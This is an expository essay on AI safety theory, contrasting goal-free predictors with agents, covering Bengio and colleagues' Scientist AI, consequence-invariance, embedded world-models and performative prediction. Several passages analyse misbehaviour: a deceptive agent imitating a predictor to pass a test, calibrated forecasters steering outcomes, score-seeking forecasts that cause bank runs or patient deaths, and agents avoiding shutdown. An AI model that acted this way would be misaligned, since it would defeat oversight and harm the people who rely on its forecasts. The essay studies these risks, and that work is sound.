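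*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, argues that agent AIs will replace tool AIs. One reason is economic. If human approval accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, better software can at most double the trader's speed, so competing firms will remove the human. The other reason is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, how long to compute and which experiments to run will learn more from the same resources. An agent can also decline to act when acting doesn't help, so with enough data it should do at least as well as the tool.

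These reasons to expect people to replace predictors with agents presuppose that the two differ. They also point to a disadvantage of keeping a predictor free of goals, since a predictor that never chooses its own experiments may learn more slowly than an agent. Choosing which records in an archive to study need not change the world outside the computer, but running an experiment does.

Branwen also denies that there is a sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment. So many drivers follow navigation software that it changes the traffic it reports on, and may make that traffic worse. The example is good evidence that a tool can be embedded, but it doesn't follow that the software has a goal for the traffic. Software with such a goal would have sent drivers wherever they reduced congestion, including down roads that were slower for them.

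If agents and predictors differ, the difference may be visible in what they do. In *Agents vs predictors concrete differentiating factors*, AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed ways to tell them apart. He was responding to the objection that a deceptive model and a model that predicts what a deceptive model would do are essentially the same. Hubinger thinks the two are similarly dangerous if they act directly in the world, but that people would need different methods to detect and control them.

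The first difference he lists is sensitivity to distributional information, meaning evidence about what kind of source the system is supposed to predict. One can test for it by filling a language model's prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. An agent that aims to behave well should ignore the examples, while a predictor should take them as evidence that the text comes from somebody who behaves badly, and continue in the same way. A related suggestion concerns programs that edit code, in a case where small local edits are safe but sweeping ones break something important. Demonstrations of local edits should keep a predictor to local edits, whereas an agent trained to make the code run faster may be hard to restrain.

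Such tests work better for models that continue text than for the Scientist AI predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements. An agent that recognised the test could also imitate a predictor's response. The tests are therefore evidence about what a system is, but a definition would need to include more about how the system produces its outputs.

### Invariance to relabelled futures

Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor's answers influence the world but deny that this makes it an agent, because training need not select the answers for their influence. They formalize this by asking what would happen if someone relabelled the possible futures.

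Let Ω be the set of possible worlds. Consider a one-to-one rearrangement σ of Ω that leaves all past facts as they were and preserves the prior probability of every event. If somebody will toss a fair coin tomorrow, and nothing else depends on the result, then swapping heads and tails is a rearrangement of this kind. For a coin known to be loaded, it isn't. A predictor *Q* is *consequence-invariant* if, for every such σ and every query that it can still express after the relabelling,

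$$Q(y\mid x)=Q(\sigma y\mid\sigma x).$$

For the fair coin, this means that heads and tails must get the same probability, 1/2.

The Bayesian posterior has this property. The dataset *D* is in the past, so σ doesn't change it, and σ preserves the prior. Therefore

$$P_n(\sigma y\mid\sigma x)=\frac{P_0(\sigma y,\sigma x,D)}{P_0(\sigma x,D)}=\frac{P_0(y,x,D)}{P_0(x,D)}=P_n(y\mid x).$$

A predictor that gives every statement the same probability is also invariant, so invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy. A half-trained predictor usually won't be invariant, because its errors may happen to favour one side. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose the requirement on training. If σ*Q* is the predictor that results from relabelling the futures in *Q*'s answers, the training objective *J* must satisfy *J*(σ*Q*) = *J*(*Q*), and the training steps must treat the two predictors alike.

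This excludes rewards for outcomes. Suppose two equally accurate predictors are mirror images of each other. Releasing the first one's answers makes an event *E*₁ more likely, and releasing the second one's answers does the same for *E*₂, which had the same prior probability. An objective that gave the first a better score because somebody preferred *E*₁ would have to give the second the better score after the relabelling, and so would break the symmetry.

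### The random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a walk along the whole numbers that starts at 0 and moves one step up or down at a time. Before each step, the system releases a probability *q* that the step will be upward, and the release affects the step. Let η be a random number between 0 and 1. In the printed version of the example, *q* is first raised to 1/4 if it is lower than that, or reduced to 3/4 if it is higher than that, and the step is then upward if η ≥ *q*.

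The inequality appears to be reversed. The chance that η ≥ *q* is 1 − *q*, so a released probability of 3/4 would produce an upward step only a quarter of the time, and only 1/2 would be self-consistent. Bengio and colleagues state that every answer between 1/4 and 3/4 is self-consistent, which is true if the step is upward when η ≤ *q*. Their symmetry argument works in both versions, and what follows uses the corrected one.

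In the corrected walk, any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 comes true, so a forecaster can steer the walk while staying accurate. To take it to +10, the forecaster releases 3/4 whenever the walk is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above. Below 10, the walk rises by an average of 1/2 per step, so it first reaches 10 after an average of 20 steps. Anybody who checked the forecasts would find that about three-quarters of the steps following a forecast of 3/4 were upward.

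The relevant relabelling swaps up and down. It replaces η with 1 − η and each released probability *q* with 1 − *q*, so that the whole walk becomes its mirror image and position *z* becomes −*z*. Under the assumption that the prior treats all possible released answers alike, this preserves the prior. A consequence-invariant predictor must then satisfy

$$Q(\text{up}\mid z)=Q(\text{down}\mid -z)=1-Q(\text{up}\mid -z).$$

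Its probabilities of an upward step at *z* and −*z* must therefore add up to 1, so the probability at 0 must be 1/2. The table applies this condition to four ways of forecasting.

| Forecaster's pattern | Probability of "up" at −5 | At 0 | At +5 | Consequence-invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull in either direction | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |
| Pull towards +10 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | No |
| Pull towards 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | Yes |
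| Pull towards the nearer of −10 and +10 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | Yes |

The definition rules out steering to a target on one side of the centre from every point on the line. But it permits steering to the centre itself, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, because the centre is its own mirror image. It also permits a pull towards +10 on the right if there is an equal pull towards −10 on the left.

More symmetries give more protection. In a second version, the walk goes round a circle and starts at a random point, so no position is special. A relabelling can then rotate the circle by any amount, so an invariant predictor has to give the same forecast everywhere. Under these rotations alone, the predictor could still keep the walk drifting in one direction, but it couldn't bring the walk to rest at a chosen place.

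Few outcomes that people care about come in mirror-image pairs. A quarrel between Alice and Bob differs from a reconciliation in much more than its label, and the prior will rarely give the two the same probability. When the probabilities differ, no relabelling simply exchanges the two outcomes, so the definition constrains a predictor's choice between them much less than its choice between +10 and −10. Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries the predictor's language can express, which they don't analyse. They also say that invariance is hard to certify from a system's answers, and they leave the exact relation between the formal definition and the plain ban on rewarding consequences to future work.

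The assumption about the prior also matters. If the prior instead assigned probability 1 to the system releasing one particular set of self-consistent answers, a predictor that gave those answers would match the posterior exactly, and so would be consequence-invariant. Those answers might be the ones that take the walk to +10. Invariance therefore keeps training from adding a preference, but doesn't remove one already built into the prior. Bengio and colleagues separately assume a neutral prior and dataset in their safety argument.

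### Whether accuracy is itself a goal

Engineers train a predictor to reduce its errors, and one could call that its goal. The usual worry about goals would then apply, since a sufficiently capable system with almost any persistent goal may benefit from gaining resources, avoiding shutdown or simplifying the world it has to predict.

The description is harmless in one sense, since, as Karnofsky remarked about Google Maps, somebody could fit a utility function to any set of actions. The worry applies only if changing the world could improve the predictor's score. That can't happen when the predictor is scored against fixed records, but if the score depends on next month's traffic and drivers read the forecasts, the predictor can improve its score by making the traffic more regular.

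Bengio and colleagues answer the objection by restricting training to fixed records. Engineers may add what happens after deployment to a larger dataset for a later run, but only as ordinary records. They may not use errors made after deployment to choose between saved versions of the predictor, as this favoured reconciliation in the laboratory example. When training involves hypothetical released answers, no learning signal may pass back through them. In the notation used for the quarrels, training may adjust *p* for a given *r*, but may not count any benefit from changing *r*.

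This is a good answer for a single training run. Over several runs, the records will increasingly contain the effects of earlier forecasts. The retraction of *Predictors as Agents* implies that a pattern created by earlier forecasts may persist in later ones, but that training doesn't push it towards futures that are easier to predict. People outside the training process might still do so. If customers move to whichever company's forecasts have the best record, and the companies copy the winners, the market selects predictors partly for making their own forecasts come true. Bengio and colleagues' ban covers the objective, the updates and the choice of saved versions, but it is hard to see how a developer could extend it to customers. One partial remedy would be to publish track records only for questions that the forecasts couldn't have affected.

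### When the category holds

An embedded predictor is possible, but whether a given system is one depends on its history as well as its answers. The evidence and the prior determine an honest answer to a question such as whether a bridge has a crack, so the predictor has no choice to make. When a question has several self-consistent answers, something else has to choose among them. Bengio and colleagues assign that choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm. The scaffold then selects between futures, so the trained component can remain a predictor.

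An embedded predictor remains a predictor if nobody has rewarded or selected it for the effects of its released answers, and if its prior doesn't favour particular answers because of their effects. The first condition also rules out selecting it for forecasts that made themselves accurate. A record of accurate forecasts can't establish either condition. In the random walk, the forecaster that steers to +10 is as well calibrated as the one that always says 1/2, so an inspector would need to know how the developers trained and chose the system.

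## World-models: the part that needs no goal

An embedded predictor has to represent a world that contains it. Ontological crises are the only difficulty Demski and Garrabrant group under embedded world-models that is usually described in terms of what the reasoner wants. The descriptions of the others apply to a predictor almost word for word, although how much harm those difficulties do depends on what people ask the predictor.

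### When every hypothesis is wrong

A reasoner that is smaller than the world probably won't have the true world among its hypotheses. It can still predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis. Let π(*h*) be the prior probability of hypothesis *h*, and *h*(*e*) the probability that *h* gives to the whole sequence of evidence *e*. The reasoner's own probability for the evidence, *M*(*e*), is a sum over all its hypotheses that includes the term π(*h*)*h*(*e*). Therefore

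$$M(e)\ge \pi(h)\,h(e),\qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log_2 M(e)\;\le\;-\log_2 h(e)+\log_2\frac{1}{\pi(h)}.$$

The left side of the second inequality is the reasoner's total loss in bits. If *h* started with a probability of 1/1024, that loss can exceed *h*'s by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence. Over 10,000 forecasts, that averages at most a thousandth of a bit per forecast. The guarantee holds whether or not *h* is true, and it doesn't involve a goal.

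But it compares the reasoner only with its own hypotheses, which may all be bad. Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong without realizability. The posterior may oscillate forever. The probabilities may be uncalibrated, so that events given a 70% chance don't happen about 70% of the time. The reasoner may also misjudge averages, latent variables (causes that aren't recorded directly) and causal structure.

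Suppose a predictor has only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 1/3 of the time or 2/3 of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3, and each tail halves them. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10, so the odds favour one hypothesis by about 1,000 to 1. As the tosses continue, the favoured hypothesis will switch again and again. Most of the time the predictor gives heads a probability close to 1/3 or 2/3, although heads come up half the time. Yet its total log loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than 1 bit.

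Errors about latent variables can be harder to notice. Suppose a parcel weighs 10 kg, and one scale reads about 10 kg while a faulty one reads about 12. If every hypothesis treats both scales as unbiased and equally precise, a predictor given equal numbers of readings from each will converge on 11 kg and become more confident as readings accumulate. Scoring the predictor on those readings won't expose the mistake, because 11 kg fits them best of the available hypotheses.

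A system that only had to forecast the next reading could tolerate this. The Scientist AI predictor can't, because people would use it to find out whether a product is safe, not whether its maker will call it safe. Its guardrail also has to predict what releasing an answer would cause, which depends on causal structure. Demski and Garrabrant note that AIXI's predictions have bounded loss without realizability, but all existing proofs that its actions are good assume it. Removing the goal therefore removes one reason to need a true hypothesis, but answering questions about latent causes is another.

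Bengio and colleagues assume realizability, which requires at least one causal model in the predictor's class to be correct. They call a model correct if conditioning the prior on it yields the true probabilities. They justify the assumption by the generality of the language, since a model may use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length. This should be enough to express every known scientific model, by the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

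The argument has some force, because the trained predictor is itself a program and the class can therefore describe the process that produces its answers. Joint AIXI's behaviour, by contrast, lay outside its own hypotheses. But a language that can express every known theory may still be unable to express the true one. Soares points out that the world looked Newtonian to earlier scientists, and asks which set of possible worlds definitely contains reality if physics may surprise us again.

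Another difficulty is that the prior gives longer models less probability. A correct model that took a million bits to write down would start with a probability of roughly 2 to the power of −1,000,000, and the bounded-loss guarantee would let the predictor's total loss exceed that model's by about a million bits. Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior may be wrong if the models are misspecified. Realizability therefore remains a problem for a predictor, and more so for one that answers questions about hidden causes.

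### Logical uncertainty

A reasoner can have the right model and still not know what follows from it, just as someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. This is logical uncertainty, and it disrupts Bayesian learning, which requires each hypothesis to assign a probability to the evidence. A predictor that can't work out what a theory implies can't calculate how much the evidence supports it. Faster computers wouldn't remove the problem, since Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with every consequence of a sufficiently rich theory. The problem arises whether or not the reasoner has a goal. In the Scientist AI design, the prior and the data determine the exact posterior, but the predictor may lack the computing power to find it. A released answer of 0.3 can therefore reflect uncertainty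 about the world, uncertainty about what the predictor's data imply, or both. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this computational uncertainty to future work.

### Putting the predictor in the world

Rob Bensinger, who wrote a series of posts about naturalized induction, calls the dualistic alternative Cartesian and treats Solomonoff's predictor as its standard example.

Soares shows that a smaller version of Solomonoff's predictor would still leave itself out. If it considers only programs that run for at most a million steps between observations, it must itself take more than a million steps to run them all. The world that contains it has to run for at least as long, so that world isn't among its hypotheses, and the predictor gives probability zero to its own existence.

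Soares concludes that an embedded reasoner must be able to reason about worlds it can't compute, which again raises the problem of logical uncertainty. The Scientist AI design avoids assigning the true world zero probability just because it can't compute that world. Its causal models are programs that return the mechanism for any requested variable, so a model can describe a world without simulating all of it.

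Researchers have found it hard even to state the problem exactly. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring modelled an agent as a collection of bits in the memory of the program that computes its world. Wyeth and Hutter think this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Soares objects that people would have to supply a distribution that already describes their beliefs about the environment.

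Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a newer approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in late 2021, and Kosoy explained it in the AXRP podcast episode *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). The theory has to define when a universe is running a given program, and ordinary probability makes this question trivial. For a reasoner certain that 2 + 2 = 4, every universe counts as running the sum. The theory therefore lets the reasoner be uncertain about what a program will output without committing to a single probability.

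### Bridging hypotheses

A world-model also has to connect to the data, since a theory about particles isn't stated in terms of anybody's records. Demski and Garrabrant describe a possible arrangement with three parts: what the reasoner knows by introspection, its hypotheses about the universe, and a *bridging hypothesis* that links the two. Suppose a predictor receives a string of 0s and 1s from a sensor facing a lamp. A 1 might mean that the lamp is on, or it might mean that the lamp is off. In the second case, the lamp has been off at exactly the times when we would have thought it was on. Both explanations fit the string perfectly, but they imply opposite answers about whether the lamp is on.

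In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger calls bridge hypotheses extremely awkward. He worries that we might penalize their complexity wrongly relative to that of hypotheses about the physical world. For example, if the penalty on complicated bridges is too small, a predictor could combine an almost empty universe with a bridge long enough to contain the whole dataset. He also worries that a framework suited to one kind of brain might fail once the reasoner expands onto new hardware. A predictor could have the same trouble with a new kind of sensor.

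A designer can avoid much of this by fixing the bridge in advance. The article *ontology identification* describes a version of AIXI with a built-in model of how simulated light striking its webcam becomes data, and acknowledges that this skips most of the problem of naturalized induction. Similarly, in the Scientist AI design, each record contains a statement, and the predictor conditions both on the record containing the statement and on the statement being true. The lamp's record might be "The sensor output 1 at noon." Whether the lamp was on is then a latent question, which other evidence can help answer. The contextualization process does much of the bridge-building that the predictor would otherwise have to do.

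Part of the dualistic picture remains here. Bengio and colleagues treat the selection of statements for the dataset as exogenous, meaning that nothing inside the causal model causes it. In a real archive, events largely determine which records exist. A hospital has more records about people who fell ill. The probability model could still represent a correlation between illness and record-keeping, but the causal model would omit the mechanism behind it.

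### Statements about released answers

The design puts the predictor's output inside its world-model. Bengio and colleagues build the language in levels. The lowest contains ordinary statements, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030." The next adds statements about the system's answers to questions about rain and other ordinary matters. Higher levels, which continue without end, add statements about its answers to questions that mention released answers.

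Each added statement concerns one binary digit of one released answer. In binary, 0.75 is 0.11, so if the system releases 0.75 as the probability of rain, the statements that the first and second digits are 1 are both true. An extra digit shows whether the system released a number at all. Each statement also specifies *n*, the number of records in the training data, to distinguish the answers of successive versions of the predictor.

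This lets the predictor reason about its effects on the world without containing a copy of itself, because the model needs variables for the predictor's answers but not for the circuits that compute them. The levels also stop a statement from quoting itself, since it can mention only questions from lower levels. But an ordinary sentence can still refer to itself by description, as in "The system will give a low probability to the statement in file 7," where file 7 contains that sentence. The levels therefore don't rule out self-defeating forecasts. Reflective oracles handle these by randomizing.

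If the model includes the predictor's own answers, the predictor has to forecast them too. To know tomorrow's answer, it might have to do tomorrow's computation today, so it will often have only a probability for that answer. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues constructed are similarly uncertain about their own next actions. Their predictions are guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities when one of their hypotheses is the true universe, so self-prediction raises the problem of realizability again.

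Bengio and colleagues also exclude any causal model in which a predictor's released answers cause any of the *n* records it was trained on. This rule reflects the fact that causes come before their effects. Suppose the training data end in June and the system answers its first question in July. A forecast released in July may cause a bank run that newspapers report in August, but it can't have caused a newspaper story from May.

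The rule covers only the version trained on those records, so an earlier version's answers may have shaped some of them. It also excludes only causal influence, so last year's forecasts may still be evidence about this year's, because similar training produced both. The rule would be false if developers released answers from a half-trained predictor and added the results to the data for the same training run.

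### Which run is this?

Anthropic reasoning, which concerns how many copies of oneself exist, matters here because a query leads to the same memoryless computation whether it comes from training, a test or a user. Suppose developers run a query nine times in tests and once for a user. If all ten runs get equal weight, the probability that "this run" is the user's is 1/10, even though a user's run is certain to take place.

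The Scientist AI language is geared towards questions about what happens. Its statements must describe definite properties of the world, and "This answer will reach a user" isn't definite until someone specifies which answer is meant. Contextualization would have to replace "this answer" with a description of a particular release. The predictor could then assign the event a probability without first working out which run it is in.

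The correct answer can still depend on whether the system will release an answer. Suppose the system is asked whether people will leave a town, and they will leave with probability 0.8 if it releases a flood warning and 0.1 if it doesn't. A predictor that assigns probability 0.5 to a warning should answer 0.45. If a do() clause in the query specifies whether the system releases the warning, the answer is 0.8 or 0.1, and the predictor doesn't have to guess whether it is in training or deployment.

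Rewording the question doesn't remove every anthropic difficulty. Suppose two theories start out equally likely, one in which a single computer receives exactly the predictor's data and one in which a thousand computers do. If the predictor conditions only on at least one computer receiving these data, the odds stay even. If it treats itself as randomly chosen from all the computers that might exist, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the world with a thousand computers. Somebody able to run many simulations might exploit this shift in the odds.

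Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. The disagreement matters even for a predictor without a goal, because the two methods give different probabilities for an ordinary fact about the world. The Scientist AI predictor conditions on the contents of a dataset, which looks more like the method that keeps the odds even, as long as the model singles out one dataset. Soares expects an exact statement of naturalized induction to help explain how a reasoner's own existence should affect its beliefs.

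### What a question refers to

People ask about things like recessions, infections and chairs far more often than about particles. A predictor much smaller than the world needs high-level models that contain these things. It also needs a way to move between levels of description and handle contradictions between them. Demski and Garrabrant say that standard probabilistic reasoning doesn't account for this very well, and the problem applies equally to a system with no goal.

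Bengio and colleagues allow theories such as physics and chemistry to coexist in one causal model, but expect to need a formalism that handles abstraction better. One of their examples suggests why. A causal model can treat an object's mass in kilograms as the cause of its mass in pounds, or the other way round, and their framework gives no way to tell these two models apart, even though interventions would have different effects in each. If kilograms cause pounds, an intervention that doubles the mass in pounds leaves the mass in kilograms unchanged, which is absurd. A user who asked "What if the parcel were twice as heavy?" could get a different answer depending on the unit.

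An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a better model of the world in which its goal is no longer well defined. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) points out that the agent must then settle what the goal means before it can plan to achieve it.

A predictor has no goal to translate, which removes that half of the problem, but the questions people ask it can lose their meaning just as a goal can. For example, whether two distant stars exploded at the same moment has a definite answer in Newtonian physics, but in relativity the answer can depend on how the observer is moving, and the question doesn't specify an observer. Most questions keep their meaning. Demski and Garrabrant observe that people can keep their values when fundamental physics changes, because those values concern high-level things. Similarly, the question of whether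 there is a chair in the room has the same answer after quantum mechanics as it did before.

This problem can affect the guardrail because it estimates the probability of a harmful event that people described in advance. Suppose the description refers to a patient's death. Doctors once identified death by the end of heartbeat and breathing, but a patient on a ventilator can have both after the brain has permanently stopped working. For that patient, whether the harm had occurred would depend on the guardrail's definition of death.

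Bengio and colleagues expect a broad range of evidence to keep the predictor from misinterpreting words. The word "death" occurs in measurements, translations, medical records and arguments about what follows from a death, and an eccentric interpretation would explain all of these less simply than the ordinary one. Where several interpretations remain plausible, the predictor should divide its probability among them. If two interpretations are equally plausible, and the chance of harm is 0.2 on one and 0.001 on the other, the overall chance is about 0.1, so the more alarming interpretation still affects the estimate.

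This approach is reasonable when the evidence favours some interpretations over others. It helps less when a better theory shows that a question has no definite answer, as with the exploding stars. The trained predictor must return a number strictly between 0 and 1 for every query, and only the scaffold can decline to answer. An answer of 0.5 could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that the question no longer makes sense, and a user couldn't tell which from the number alone.

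## Decision theory: answers that change what they predict

Suppose a surveyor has to map the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders will see her map and then build the road somewhere else. Any map she draws will be wrong, however much she knows. Demski and Garrabrant use this example in their discussion of embedded world-models to show why a reasoner inside the world may be unable to describe it accurately. But the surveyor can discover the problem only by asking how the builders would respond to each possible map, and decision theory studies what would follow from each possible act. She doesn't care where the road goes, so at least part of decision theory seems to apply to a predictor.

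### Self-consistent answers

Most people who read forecasts aren't trying to disprove them. Consider a forecaster that publishes the probability of a run on a bank, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. Depositors read the forecast, and it affects what they do. Let *r*(*q*) be the chance of a run after the forecaster announces the probability *q*. The answer *q* is self-consistent if

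$$q=r(q),$$

so that it is still correct once people have heard it.

If depositors grow steadily more nervous as the forecast rises, *r*(*q*) might be 0.05 + 0.6*q*. A forecaster that announced 0.05 would raise the chance of a run to 0.08, so it would be wrong. Solving *q* = 0.05 + 0.6*q* gives 0.125, the only self-consistent answer.

Depositors might instead ignore any forecast *q* below 0.3 and panic at 0.3 or higher, so that the chance of a run is 0.05 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.9 are then both self-consistent. Evidence about the bank can't favour one over the other, because the announcement determines which is true.

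Now suppose the central bank also reads the forecast, and guarantees all deposits if the forecast is 0.5 or more. The guarantee cuts the chance of a run from 0.9 to 0.1. Any forecast below 0.5 is then too low and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high, so the forecaster, like the surveyor, has no correct answer.

This can happen only because *r* jumps at 0.5. At *q* = 0, *r*(*q*) can't be less than *q*, and at *q* = 1 it can't be greater. If *r* is continuous, its graph must therefore meet the line *r* = *q* somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, extend this to any finite number of outcomes using Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. They add that there is exactly one self-consistent forecast if any change in the forecast changes the true probabilities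 by at most some fixed fraction, less than 1, of that change. A large crowd may well respond continuously, since some depositors are more nervous than others, but an official rule with a threshold doesn't.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the same situation from the depositors' side. They imagine a powerful predictor that tells an agent what the agent will do. If the agent always does the opposite, the predictor can't share an accurate prediction. If the agent sometimes does as predicted, the predictor can control it by choosing which self-consistent prediction to announce. But the agent chooses how it responds to predictions, and can do so to its own advantage. Depositors and governments similarly shape *r*. Deposit insurance, for instance, gives people less reason to react to a forecast, and may leave a low number as the only self-consistent answer.

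### Answering at random

No fixed number works when the central bank guarantees deposits at 0.5, but a random answer can. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced *reflective oracles* in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can always answer, such as whether a given program will ever halt. An ordinary oracle can't answer all such questions about programs that consult it. That takes a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation, and so on without end. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult it, and it avoids contradiction by randomizing where a fixed answer would produce a paradox.

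Suppose the central bank asks a reflective oracle, "Is a run more likely than not?" and guarantees deposits if the answer is yes. The oracle must answer yes if the chance of a run is above 1/2 and no if it is below, but may randomize if the chance is exactly 1/2. If it always said yes, the chance would be 0.1, and if it always said no, the chance would be 0.9. Both answers would break the rule. If it says yes with probability *s*, the chance of a run is

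$$0.1\,s+0.9\,(1-s)=0.9-0.8\,s,$$

which equals 1/2 when *s* = 1/2. The oracle can therefore satisfy its rule by saying yes half the time, and in no other way. Randomizing restores continuity, because the chance of a run varies smoothly with *s* although it jumps with *q*. Game theorists resolve rock-paper-scissors similarly, by having each player choose each move a third of the time.

This would be of little use to a depositor, because the chance of a run is 1/2 only until the oracle answers. Once the central bank has heard "yes", the chance is 0.1, and anyone who knows the bank's policy can tell that a run is unlikely. Demski and Garrabrant point out that reflective oracles also require unlimited computing power. The oracles show that a theory in which reasoners consult predictions about themselves can be consistent, but they don't supply a forecast that stays correct after people hear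 it.

### Scores and honesty

When a self-consistent answer does exist, one might expect a proper scoring rule to elicit it. But most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast can't affect the event, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) finds stated explicitly in a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Without it, the best-scoring answer may be false. For the steadily nervous depositors, the expected squared error is

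$$r(q)(1-q)^2+(1-r(q))\,q^2=0.05+0.5\,q-0.2\,q^2,$$

which rises all the way from *q* = 0 to *q* = 1. The self-consistent answer, 0.125, has an expected error of about 0.109, while announcing 0 has an expected error of only 0.05. A forecaster that chose its answers for their expected score would declare a run impossible when its chance was 5%. The false forecast scores better because it calms depositors, and calm depositors are easier to predict.

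A different scoring rule would change the best answer, but that answer would still differ from the true chance of a run. The logarithmic score, for example, gives an infinite penalty for calling a run impossible when one then happens. The best answer under that rule is about 0.018, and giving it makes the true chance about 0.061.

The general pattern follows from the slope of the expected squared error, which is 2(*q* − *r*(*q*)) + *r*′(*q*)(1 − 2*q*), where *r*′(*q*) measures how strongly the forecast affects the chance of a run. At a best-scoring answer between 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so

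$$q-r(q)=r'(q)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

The error on the left is zero only if the forecast has no influence on the event at that point or is exactly 1/2. If a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the best-scoring forecast is too extreme. A best-scoring forecast under 1/2 is lower than the event's true chance, and one over 1/2 is higher.

For any strictly proper scoring rule and any answer strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a world in which that answer is the only self-consistent one but another answer scores better. The forecast's influence in this world can be weak. They also show that when the response function is smooth and drawn at random, under mild assumptions about the distribution, the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent unless it lies at an extreme. In a simulation with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random responses.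 Across the 948 that gave usable results, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.1. These were toy worlds with linear responses, so the figure only suggests how large such errors might be in practice.

For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like. Such a rule has to penalize the same mistake far more at some probabilities than at others, and the ratio between the penalties grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A human forecaster might lose millions of dollars for a small error near 2/3 and a few cents for the same error near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength.

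Choosing among self-consistent answers by their scores favours futures that are easy to predict, as with the camera in the AI laboratory. If the panicking depositors run with probability 0.1 after a low forecast and 0.97 after a high one, the self-consistent answers are 0.1 and 0.97, with expected squared errors of 0.09 and about 0.03. A forecaster that wanted a good score would therefore announce 0.97 and cause the run.

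### Repeated retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general account of predictions that influence their targets. In their example, a bank estimates that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, ℓ(*Z*; θ) for its loss on an observation *Z*, and *D*(θ) for the distribution of observations that results from using the model. They distinguish a performatively optimal model from a performatively stable one:

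$$\theta_{\text{opt}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is optimal if it has the lowest loss when its influence on the data is included. A model is stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, with those data held fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for a single probability forecast and a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable answers are exactly the self-consistent ones.

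Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one version, the chance of heads is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. The stable forecast is 0.75, which is also the chance of heads once that forecast is announced. The forecast with the lowest squared error is about 0.83, but announcing it makes the chance of heads only about 0.77.

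A common way to reach a stable model is to retrain repeatedly. Developers deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model to them and deploy that. For the bank forecaster with ample data, each round of retraining replaces the forecast *q* with *r*(*q*). If the nervous depositors first hear 0.5, the next three forecasts are 0.35, 0.26 and 0.206, and later ones approach 0.125. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges quickly if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere) and the data change little enough when the model changes. If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge.

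*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital where the forecasts would never settle. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get the extra care, so a model trained on the resulting data predicts 20%. That removes the care, and the next model predicts 90% again. A predictor that optimized its score would predict exactly 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the extra care, and 90% of these patients would die.

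The table compares the three ways of answering the bank-run question.

| How people respond | Self-consistent answers | Answer with the lowest expected squared error | Result of repeated retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors grow steadily more nervous | 0.125 | 0 | Approaches 0.125 |
| Depositors panic from 0.3 up | 0.05 and 0.9 | 0.05 | Stays at 0.05 or 0.9, depending on the first forecast |
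| The central bank guarantees deposits from 0.5 up | None | 0.5 | Alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 |

Researchers disagree about which kind of model to aim for, largely because they have different users in mind. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, observe that a stable model can have a much higher loss than the optimal one, and develop methods for finding the optimum directly. Aiming for the optimum makes sense for a lender who measures the loss in money and may prefer borrowers who repay. Stability is the better aim for a predictor, which is supposed to give true answers, because lowering its loss by changing the world doesn't make its answers any truer.

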